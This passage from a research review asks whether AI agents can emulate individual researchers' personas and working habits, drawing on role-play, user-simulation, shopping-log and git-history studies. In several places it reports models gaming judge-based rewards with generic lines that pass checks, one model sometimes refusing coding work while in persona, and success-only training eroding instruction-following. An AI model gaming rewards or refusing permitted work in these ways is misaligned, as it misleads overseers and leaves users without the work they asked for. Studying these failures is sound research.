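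After plain RLVR, the PersonaGym score for speaking like the persona fell from 2.44 to 2.13, but the score for choosing the action the persona would take rose from 2.69 to 2.84. This is the opposite of the feared pattern, in which an emulation keeps a researcher's voice but loses their conduct. However, the model only had to describe an action, which is much easier than working that way with tools for hundreds of steps.

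The main limitation is the small amount of training. The model made eight attempts at each of about 7,500 problems, or about 60,000 attempts in total, compared with more than 100 million for Reflection's Beam model. If a style becomes slightly less common with each update, as the replicator equation predicts, a short run would show only the beginning of the effect.

### Assistant training

Personas might also fail because developers have trained the model to be a helpful assistant, whether or not it had agent training. One way to test this is to ask an assistant model to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and several other models.

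In one test by Naous and colleagues, a model plays a user who has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A user who needed help shouldn't then supply the answer. GPT-4o answered anyway in 61% of 2,000 conversations, Llama 3 8B in 37% and GPT-4o mini in 20%. Naous and colleagues describe this as a return to the assistant role, but a real user might also guess, and they give no figure for human users. The models also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had.

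Naous and colleagues then trained a model the same size as Llama 3 8B to predict what real users wrote in about 344,000 conversations. It kept to the user's role 94% of the time and was much better at ending conversations. They started from the pretrained version of Llama, and starting from the assistant version gave worse predictions. So assistant training seems to have made the model harder to train to play someone else. Llama 3 was trained without RLVR, so RLVR can't explain its failures.

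Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users less directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train assistants in conversation with different simulated users, then asked 283 people which assistants they preferred. An assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

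Persona descriptions such as "Be Impatient" closed part of this gap. On a separate benchmark, assistants that practised with plain role-play beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. This rose to 61.3% when the role-play used persona descriptions and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. Larger fine-tuned simulators improved the results further, while larger role-playing models helped little or not at all. The fine-tuned simulator had started as an assistant model, so the assistant's habits aren't permanent. Fine-tuning on data about how people really behave can change them more than a description in the prompt can.

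Both studies concern the user's side of a conversation, which is almost the opposite of the assistant's. A researcher persona is much closer to the Assistant, so an emulated researcher's slips out of role might be harder to notice. For instance, it might answer every question, even ones the original researcher would have called badly posed.

Assistant training often also includes reinforcement learning from human preferences. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this pushes models towards a cheerful helpfulness that conflicts with playing someone depressed or disagreeable. They mention simulated patients who recover from depression after one turn of conversation. Reinforcement learning could therefore be part of the cause even where training on automatic checks and agent tasks is not.

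### Pretraining and growing ability

Some habits may come from pretraining. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, personas had little consistent effect across stories in Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, which predate heavy agent training, or in the newer GPT-OSS 120B. If agent training were the main cause, GPT-OSS should have had the lowest consistency score for the conversational persona, but it scored 0.29, well below Llama and slightly above GPT-4o.

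The researchers attribute the story's influence to associations in pretraining text between medicine and consultation, and between computing and documents. They tested this with a fourth game, set in a kitchen. Before running it, they predicted that agents would talk more than the average for the first three games, because writing about cooking often involves people working together. Talking made up 21.3% of GPT-4o's actions, compared with an average of 17.7% for the first three games. The prediction was correct but fairly easy to meet, because the computer game had lowered the average. Nobody examined the pretraining text itself.

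A more capable model might also ignore a persona because it finds a better way to do the task. This could explain why stability rises with size in the Llama family. But ability and agent training don't always make a model ignore personas. Claude Opus 4.8 is a strong agent model, yet it sometimes refused to write code in the librarian experiment by Salomon and colleagues. How developers train a model to treat personas may matter more than how much agent training it gets.

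These explanations could all be true. Pretraining could teach a model to associate programming with frequent testing, assistant training could attach that association to the default character, and agent training could then strengthen it. A single test of a finished model can't show how much each stage contributed.

### Reasoning models and role-play

*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) gave an early reason to suspect reinforcement learning. It compared 24 models on six role-play benchmarks in February 2025 and concluded that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were poorly suited to role-play. Those models are now well behind the leading ones, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

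Even then, it was weak evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause. The most direct comparison was between ordinary models and versions of them trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. These versions were worse at role-play, but they had learned from another model's text rather than through reinforcement learning, much like the fine-tuned copies in Oh and colleagues' experiment.

Reasoning can also hurt role-play without any change in training. When Feng and colleagues asked ordinary models to think step by step, results tended to fall on four benchmarks and rise on two. In a sample of failures, the reasoning had distracted the model from its character or made its language too formal. An agent also reasons between its actions, so it might drift out of character in the same way, whatever its training rewarded.

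### Rewarding a model for staying in character

More recent work has used reinforcement learning to strengthen personas. Abdulhai and colleagues trained models to play a patient, a student and a conversation partner. The reward depended on whether another model judged each line to fit the character. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%, but the final score used the same kind of judgment, so the trained models may partly have learned to write lines that pass this check.

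*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models with rewards that a program can compute. Before replying, the model had to state which aspects of the character mattered, such as their knowledge or worldview. It earned reward for choosing the same aspects as the reference answer and for using similar wording. This training, with only 650 examples, raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on a role-play benchmark from 3.73 to 3.83, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.59. However, fine-tuning slightly improved a small Llama model.

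Rewarding a model for playing a character doesn't guarantee that it stays in character. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that models could earn high ratings with gestures and phrases that would suit almost any character. After training with a standard method, all three models had higher overall role-play scores, but two were less faithful to their characters.

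| Model | Character fidelity before | After standard training | After profile-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 |

The profile-weighted method measures how much the model's uncertainty about each word changes when the character's profile is removed. Words with a large change get more credit when the reply scores well and less blame when it scores badly. The method restored fidelity on both Qwen models but did not help Llama. The trained models also followed a reasoning template that the original models lacked, which may account for some of the changes.

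An emulated researcher would need rewards of this kind for its actions as well as its dialogue, so the judge would have to examine both. *CustomerSim* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for personas still concerns fictional characters in games and open conversation rather than people carrying out a task.

### Studies that come close to the missing experiment

No study seems to have compared how a model works with tools before and after reinforcement learning on agent tasks, with the same personas assigned to both versions. Two studies each do part of this.

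*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 runs of an agent before reinforcement learning with 100 runs afterward. General shell commands fell from 22.6% of tool calls to 13.9%, as the agent used service-specific tools more. In a second harness, the trained agent more often recovered from failed commands and reread what it had written to check it. Reinforcement learning can therefore change working habits, although Le and colleagues saw little change in a small model whose success rate barely improved. The *OpenForgeRL* comparison did not involve personas.

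Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained Seed-OSS-36B to find the code responsible for a bug and, in a separate task, to answer hard questions by searching documents. The requests were vague, so the agent could ask a simulated user for details. Each user had a preference about how the agent asked questions, such as one at a time, only at the beginning, or always with answers to choose from.

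| Version | Bug-finding score | Preferences followed | Search score | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.6 | 69.1% | 18.2 | 64.8% |
| Reward for task success only | 56.8 | 57.4% | 25.5 | 48.2% |
| Rewards for success, easy questions and preferences | 56.3 | 89.3% | 26.6 | 76.9% |

This is the best evidence so far that training an agent only for success can make it less responsive to instructions about how to behave. It also shows that the loss can be avoided, because rewarding the agent for following preferences as well barely reduced its task performance.

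In a run that rewarded success and easy questions but not preferences, the agent got better at following preferences it had never seen in training, but began to get worse after about 100 of the 200 training steps. Its compliance with one request, to format questions as JSON data, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. A shorter experiment would not have shown this decline, which is another reason for caution about the small effect of RLVR in Oh and colleagues' runs.

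The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether training makes agents better at following instructions it doesn't reward. Oh and colleagues found that including personas in the training prompts raised fidelity without any reward for it. Sun and colleagues included user preferences in their training examples, but an agent rewarded only for success followed them less. This may be because a model can play a carpenter and still solve a mathematics problem, whereas following a preference for no questions can make an agent fail when a request is vague. If so, the parts of a researcher's persona most at risk are those that make automatic checks harder to pass.

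A preference about questions is still much simpler than a persona. The user states it directly, and it covers only what the agent asks, not how it reads, edits or tests. The percentages leave out conversations where the agent asked nothing, so each version's score comes from a different set of conversations. The starting model was also already a fully trained assistant.

### Designing the full experiment

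The full experiment also needs runs without a persona, because agent training changes the default. Suppose the original makes its first edit at step 40 on average. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| Version | First edit, no persona | First edit, with persona | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 12 | 26 | 50% |
| After, if the habit carries over to the persona | 9 | 15 | 19% |
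| After, if only the default changes | 9 | 26 | 55% |

The second row would support an override, and the third would support the persona selection model in its purest form.

To find out whether reinforcement learning is responsible, the experimenter would also need a version of the model trained to imitate successful runs. If its persona weakened as much as it did with reinforcement learning, any training on agent work might have the same effect. Another version could be trained by reinforcement learning with personas in its prompts, to test whether this works with tools as it did for mathematics.

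Even with these versions, later steps are hard to compare. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that an agent's earlier actions determine what it sees next, so two versions of a model soon face different situations. If one version tests less after step 20, it may have lost the habit, or it may already have found the bug. The experimenter could give both versions the same record of a half-finished task and compare their next actions. These records should include some from each version, since the record can influence the next action.

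## How closely do agents follow the recorded steps of real people?

Measuring how well a model emulates a person requires a record of what that person does. Researchers seldom leave a step-by-step record of their work, but online shoppers do, because a browser can log every search and click. Several teams have used these logs to test whether a language model can predict a real person's next action. Shopping is very different from research, but it seems to be the only computer work for which experimenters have compared models with real people step by step, both with and without personas and before and after training on human records.

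### Predicting the next click

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to the logging. At each step, the model received the text of the current page and everything the customer had seen and done so far in that session. It then had to predict the next action, which could be a click, a typed search or leaving the site. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly, down to the product clicked or the words typed. DeepSeek-R1, the best model without extra training, was right 11.86% of the time. The models had no persona, so they were predicting the behaviour of an unknown customer.

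The models tended to err by carrying on or buying something when the real customer closed the window, even though customers left without buying in 86% of the sessions. The models also kept their first search and narrowed it with filters, while customers rarely used filters and searched an average of 2.82 times per session. When one customer typed "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, Claude instead clicked on a product from the misspelled search.

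Lu and colleagues suspect that the models buy too much because developers train and evaluate them on completing tasks, but they did not test this explanation.

Training on the customers' recorded actions raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 4.25% to 16.67%, and to 17.26% when each action came with a reason generated by Claude. The trained model also became better at correcting searches and at leaving without buying. A typical training run took about three hours on 64 processors, so the models' default habits weren't hard to change, whatever caused them.

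The low percentages may exaggerate how much the models differed from the customers. A page may list dozens of products, and the same person might click on a different one the next day. The models also saw only text, while customers could see pictures. Nobody measured how often customers would repeat their own choices, so we don't know how far 17% is from the best possible score.

### Adding a persona

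*OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the data needed to test personas. A browser extension recorded 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks and occasionally asked them why they had just done something. The shoppers also completed a survey about their background, shopping habits and personality, and some gave an interview. Four models then tried to predict 902 actions by 15 of these shoppers.

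| Model | Correct without persona | Correct with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52% | 14.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31% | 8.31% |

The personas did not improve the accuracy of any model. GPT-4.1 made five more correct predictions without them and DeepSeek-R1 made seven more, but these differences could easily be due to chance. With a persona, three of the models were slightly better at predicting the type of action, such as a click or a search, but GPT-4.1 was worse at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase.

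Much of this failure comes from missing detail in the personas rather than from trained habits overriding them. A survey may show that someone is careful with money and reads reviews, but that isn't enough to predict which of thirty headphones they will click on. A trained habit more plausibly explains why neither Claude nor Llama predicted any of the 40 times shoppers left the site in the test. These models are old by current standards, and newer ones might use the personas better.

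### Training on shoppers' records

In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same shoppers to test whether training makes a persona more useful. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with fine-tuning on recorded actions, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for matching the shopper's actual actions, so the model got no reward for a purchase unless the shopper had also bought the product.

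| Training | Correct without persona | Correct with persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.20% | 7.32% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.27% | 24.72% |
| Fine-tuning only | 35.37% | 35.14% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 37.80% | 39.58% |

Nearly all the improvement came from training on the records. Without a persona, the full training raised accuracy by 27.6 percentage points, and adding the persona raised it by another 1.8, or 16 more correct predictions out of 902. The model had mostly learned how people shop on Amazon, and only a little about how individuals differ.

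The persona made more difference to predictions of how the session would end. The fully trained model scored 79.45 with the persona and 59.73 without it when predicting whether a shopper would buy or leave, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. This is encouraging for emulated researchers, because knowing when to stop matters more than clicking the same link as a real person.

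The trained model was clearly using the personas. When the experimenters shuffled them so that they no longer matched the shoppers, accuracy fell to 28.94%, well below the score with no persona. The model may have learned what a price-conscious person tends to do, or it may have recognised a particular shopper from its training and recalled that person's habits. The paper doesn't specify whether the test shoppers also appeared in the training data, and there were only 49 shoppers in all. If they did, the persona may have served mainly to identify the shopper. That would still be useful to someone who has the real person's records, but it wouldn't show that a description alone is enough to predict what someone will do.

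The comparison without training is also a poor test of personas, because the prompt included a warning about the persona: "DO NOT RELY ON IT".

*Customer-R1* also shows that reinforcement learning can teach bad habits even when it rewards similarity to people. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone predicted 831 clicks and four typed searches, and never predicted that a shopper would leave. Most human actions are clicks, so the model could earn plenty of reward without learning rarer actions. Fine-tuning it on the records first largely prevented this.

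An experimenter can measure what a person's records add to a persona by testing the persona with and without them. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) does this for people's daily activities. Some of its simulated people receive a persona that the real person wrote, and others receive a persona plus two full days of that person's recorded activity. A control group receives only a name and pronouns. A similar design would work for simulating researchers, with two recorded projects in place of the two days. Another group could receive the recorded projects without a persona, to test whether the persona is needed.

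### From one step to a whole session

In the prediction tests, the model is always given what the person did before each step, so one mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. An emulated researcher doesn't get these corrections. If a model is right 39.58% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a one in 10,000 chance of predicting ten steps in a row correctly. A path that differs from the recorded one could still be plausible for that person, but next-step accuracy doesn't measure this. *THEATRON* (2026) makes the related criticism that most tests measure imitation, plausibility or the next step, and few check whether different personas lead to stable and distinct behaviour over a long run.

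In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had agents work through whole sessions. Forty people each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. For each person, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet then did the same tasks with a persona based on them. The persona drew on a survey, the person's description of their daily routine and shopping habits, and a shopping style. That style was inferred partly from the person's recorded behaviour, so the agent had some information about the sessions it was supposed to reproduce.

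In aggregate, the agents resembled the people, sending an average of 2.1 messages per session compared with 1.9. But they clicked on more of the recommended products (1.9 against 1.2) and followed up more of the assistant's suggested questions. An agent chose the same product as the person it was imitating in only 1.3% of sessions.

Sun and colleagues also compared the order of actions by counting the changes needed to turn one list of actions into the other. For example, suppose a person asks Rufus a question, clicks on a product and adds it to the cart. The agent takes the same three actions in the same order, but also clicks on a suggested question and reads a review. Removing those two extra actions makes the lists identical. Two changes divided by the length of the longer list, five, gives a distance of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.6. The average similarity in the study was only 0.11.

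That number is hard to interpret because the study had no agents without a persona and did not compare the people's sessions with each other. A similarity of 0.11 would suggest that the persona helped if two strangers typically scored 0.02. But if the same person doing the task twice also scored 0.11, the agent could hardly have done better.

The mismatch may be different in programming. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) compared developers' recorded actions in their code editors with records simulated by a language model. In one example, a real developer fixing a crash in a login handler looked around the code, returned to places they had already visited and undid an edit. The simulated developer went straight to the repair. Real developers also seem to have spent considerable time reading before making changes. The study tested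 the model's simulation of a developer, not an agent's own work. Still, the simulated developer was more direct than real developers are, while Sun and colleagues' agents explored more than the real shoppers did, so an experimenter can't assume that agents always differ from people in the same direction.

### What researchers' papers record

Most of the available records of researchers' work are finished papers. Gu and colleagues collected the introductions to researchers' first-author papers and divided each into background, motivation, approach and solution. They gave a model a researcher's papers on older topics and asked it to reason about the researcher's newest topic. This tests whether the model can reconstruct the argument of a new paper, which the researcher probably wrote after doing most of the work.

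The human evaluation is more discouraging than the automatic scores. Three senior PhD students judged whether the model had carried over the researcher's way of thinking or had merely imitated past work. Given the researcher's earlier papers, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 2% of cases and Qwen3 235B in none. In about half the cases, GPT-5.1 merely imitated the earlier research. Giving the models other papers on the new topic raised the success rates only to 4% and 1%. The judges agreed only moderately, and a "way of thinking" is hard to judge from an introduction, but the rates are so low that a different conclusion is unlikely.

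Training on the papers did not help much either. Gu and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3 8B for each researcher, and these versions scored 3.43 out of 5 for matching the real paper's meaning, compared with 3.41 for the untrained model with no history. A single version trained on all the researchers together scored lower, at 2.99, although its wording overlapped more with the real papers.

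This contrasts with the large gains from training on shoppers' records. One likely reason is that the shopping models were trained on the same kind of action they were tested on, while a paper contains few of the decisions that led to it. Each researcher in the main set also had only about 19 papers, and the test was deliberately set on a new topic.

*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that gives a model a structured memory of a scientist's publications. Its test, Sci-Twin, covers 200 authors. In the part meant to capture an author's style, the model sees summaries of ten papers and picks the one the author wrote next. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Two models chose correctly 37% and 42% of the time without the memory system, and 49% and 52% with it.

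Although the test describes these questions as style-based, a model can answer many of them by recognising the topic. If someone has written six papers on soil bacteria, the seventh is probably on a related subject. An emulation should be good at choosing topics, since that is part of research. But a model could answer every question correctly without knowing how the author works, such as whether they read for a month before starting an experiment or run one on the first day.

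### Decisions in the code history

Some researchers leave a better record in Git, a program that stores the history of a project's files as a series of saved changes called commits. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used these histories to reconstruct how projects changed before publication. A language model grouped related commits into research decisions, such as replacing a method or adding an experiment, and had to cite evidence from the code for each one. The resulting dataset contains 13,271 decisions from 599 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

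About 12% of these decisions were abandoned without a clear replacement, and another 12% were replaced by a later one. A finished paper would omit many of them.

Gong and colleagues then gave a model the first one, two or three decisions in a project and asked it to predict the next. Another model scored the prediction from 0 to 4, giving up to two points for the right part of the project, such as the dataset or the model's design, and up to two for the right kind of change, such as adding or removing something. Exact settings did not matter, so increasing the batch size to 16 or to 32 counted as the same decision.

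They also had a model write general advice based on 19 other projects, to see whether the advice would improve the predictions. These are the average scores on 134 projects that were not used to write the advice.

| Advice given to the model | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Based on the finished papers | 1.33 |
| Based on the decisions in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Based on the decisions in their real order | 1.62 |

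The finished papers did not help on average, and the decisions helped mainly when kept in their original order. This is the best evidence here that a record of the work contains information about research that papers leave out. Training on the decisions also helped. Qwen3 8B, a small model, scored 1.20 after fine-tuning on them and 1.51 after further reinforcement learning that rewarded similar decisions. However, the reward and the score came from the same kind of judging, so the model may partly have learned what the judge rates highly.

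Even the best of these scores is well below 4, and the test doesn't concern individuals. The training data pool many projects, and several people may have worked on each one. A model trained on these data may come to resemble a typical AI researcher more closely without resembling any particular one more closely, much as *Customer-R1* mostly learned to predict a typical shopper. To test whether a model follows an individual, an experimenter would need several projects by the same person and would compare advice based on those projects with advice based on someone else's.

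Git histories also leave out most working habits. They don't record what a researcher read, how long they thought about a strange result, or which experiments they ran without saving the code. The experimenters also removed routine engineering changes. Few projects have a usable history, since only about 4% of the papers the experimenters considered ended up in the dataset.

### The same success by a different route

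Even where people and models succeed equally often, they may reach their answers differently. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates collecting evidence from drawing a conclusion. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one.

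A perfect player would win 67.8% of games. To see why a real player wins less often, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would win with the evidence that player had collected. The difference between 67.8% and this rate is the loss from collecting poor evidence. The difference between this rate and the player's actual win rate is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion.

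| Player | Lost by collecting poor evidence | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | about 61% |
| Models reasoning at length | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | about 60% |

People and models had nearly the same success rates in this game, but for different reasons. People chose nearly the best buttons to press, while the models chose less well but made better use of what they saw. The best way to collect evidence is to keep pressing the button that currently seems most likely to be the biased one. People did this more consistently than the models, especially when their preferred button was blocked.

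This matters for an emulation because the two kinds of error have different remedies. A colleague can recheck an agent's conclusion if the evidence is good, but rechecking won't supply the missing data if the agent ran the wrong experiments.

Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. It won about as often as someone guessing, no more often than similar models without that training, and it played very differently from people. Training on human behaviour in general therefore doesn't guarantee a human strategy on a new task. But this is weak evidence against training on a person's own records, because Centaur played too badly to reveal much about whose strategy it had learned. The shopping models, which were trained on the same activity they were tested on, did become more like the shoppers.

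### Choosing a baseline

Even a complete recording of a researcher's work would show a person using human tools at human speed, so its steps may not correspond to an agent's. An agent can receive a whole file in one step, while a person may scroll through it in twenty. Two thirds of the raw events in OPeRA were scrolls, and the experimenters cut 28,904 recorded actions to 5,856 before testing any models.

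The result can depend heavily on what counts as a step. In the invented example from the start of this report, the persona moved the agent's first edit from step 9 to step 11, closing about 6% of the gap to the original's step 40. If the original's 40 steps were mostly scrolling and were equivalent to 12 of the agent's steps, the same persona would have closed 67% of the gap.

Tools also change how people work. In the earlier comparison of people and agents on the same office tasks, the people who wrote code worked much more like the agents than those who used other software. A researcher who seldom runs tests because they take ten minutes might run them constantly if they took two seconds. It is unclear whether a faithful emulation should test rarely, as the researcher did, or often, as the researcher would in the agent's position. The second seems better for someone who wants to rely on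 the researcher's judgement, but old records don't directly show what the researcher would do with faster tools.

There are several possible baselines.

| Baseline | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records, such as code histories and notes | Real projects over months or years | Human tools, and many steps missing |
| The original directing agents | What the original approves, corrects or stops | The agent still chooses most of the steps |
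| The original solving new tasks with the agent's tools | Steps that match the agent's in kind | Unfamiliar tools and few tasks |
| The original choosing the next step in half-finished work | Different choices in the same situation | No evidence about a whole run |

Recording the original while they direct agents would be the most natural choice for researchers who already work that way. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could collect some of the data. It displays a coding agent's steps and lets the user go back to an earlier one, give a correction and continue from there. Each correction marks a choice the user found unacceptable. The absence of a correction is harder to interpret, because the user may have agreed, not noticed or not cared enough to intervene. The baseline would also include the agent's own habits, so an emulation that edits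 at step 9 would look faithful even if the original only allowed that edit because stopping the agent was too much trouble.

Having the original solve new tasks with the agent's tools avoids this, since the original would choose every action. They would need time to get used to the tools first, or the record would mostly show a beginner's habits. The tasks should be new to both the original and the model, so that neither can remember the solution. The cost would probably limit the experiment to a few short tasks, which would reveal little about long-term behavior such as abandoning a project after three months.

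The experimenter could test some of those longer decisions with little effort by using half-finished work. For example, the experimenter might show the original a failed experiment from the sixth week of a project and ask whether to repeat it, change it or drop the idea. The emulation would get the same record and question. People don't always do what they say they would, so the experimenter would need to check at least some of the answers against decisions the original made in real projects.

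With any of these baselines, the person being emulated should make some of the same decisions twice, far enough apart to forget their first answers. If they agree with themselves 70% of the time, an emulation that agrees with them 65% of the time is doing very well. The experimenter should also give the same decisions to a second researcher in the same field. If that researcher agrees with the first person 64% of the time, the emulation may have learned little beyond what most people in the field would do.
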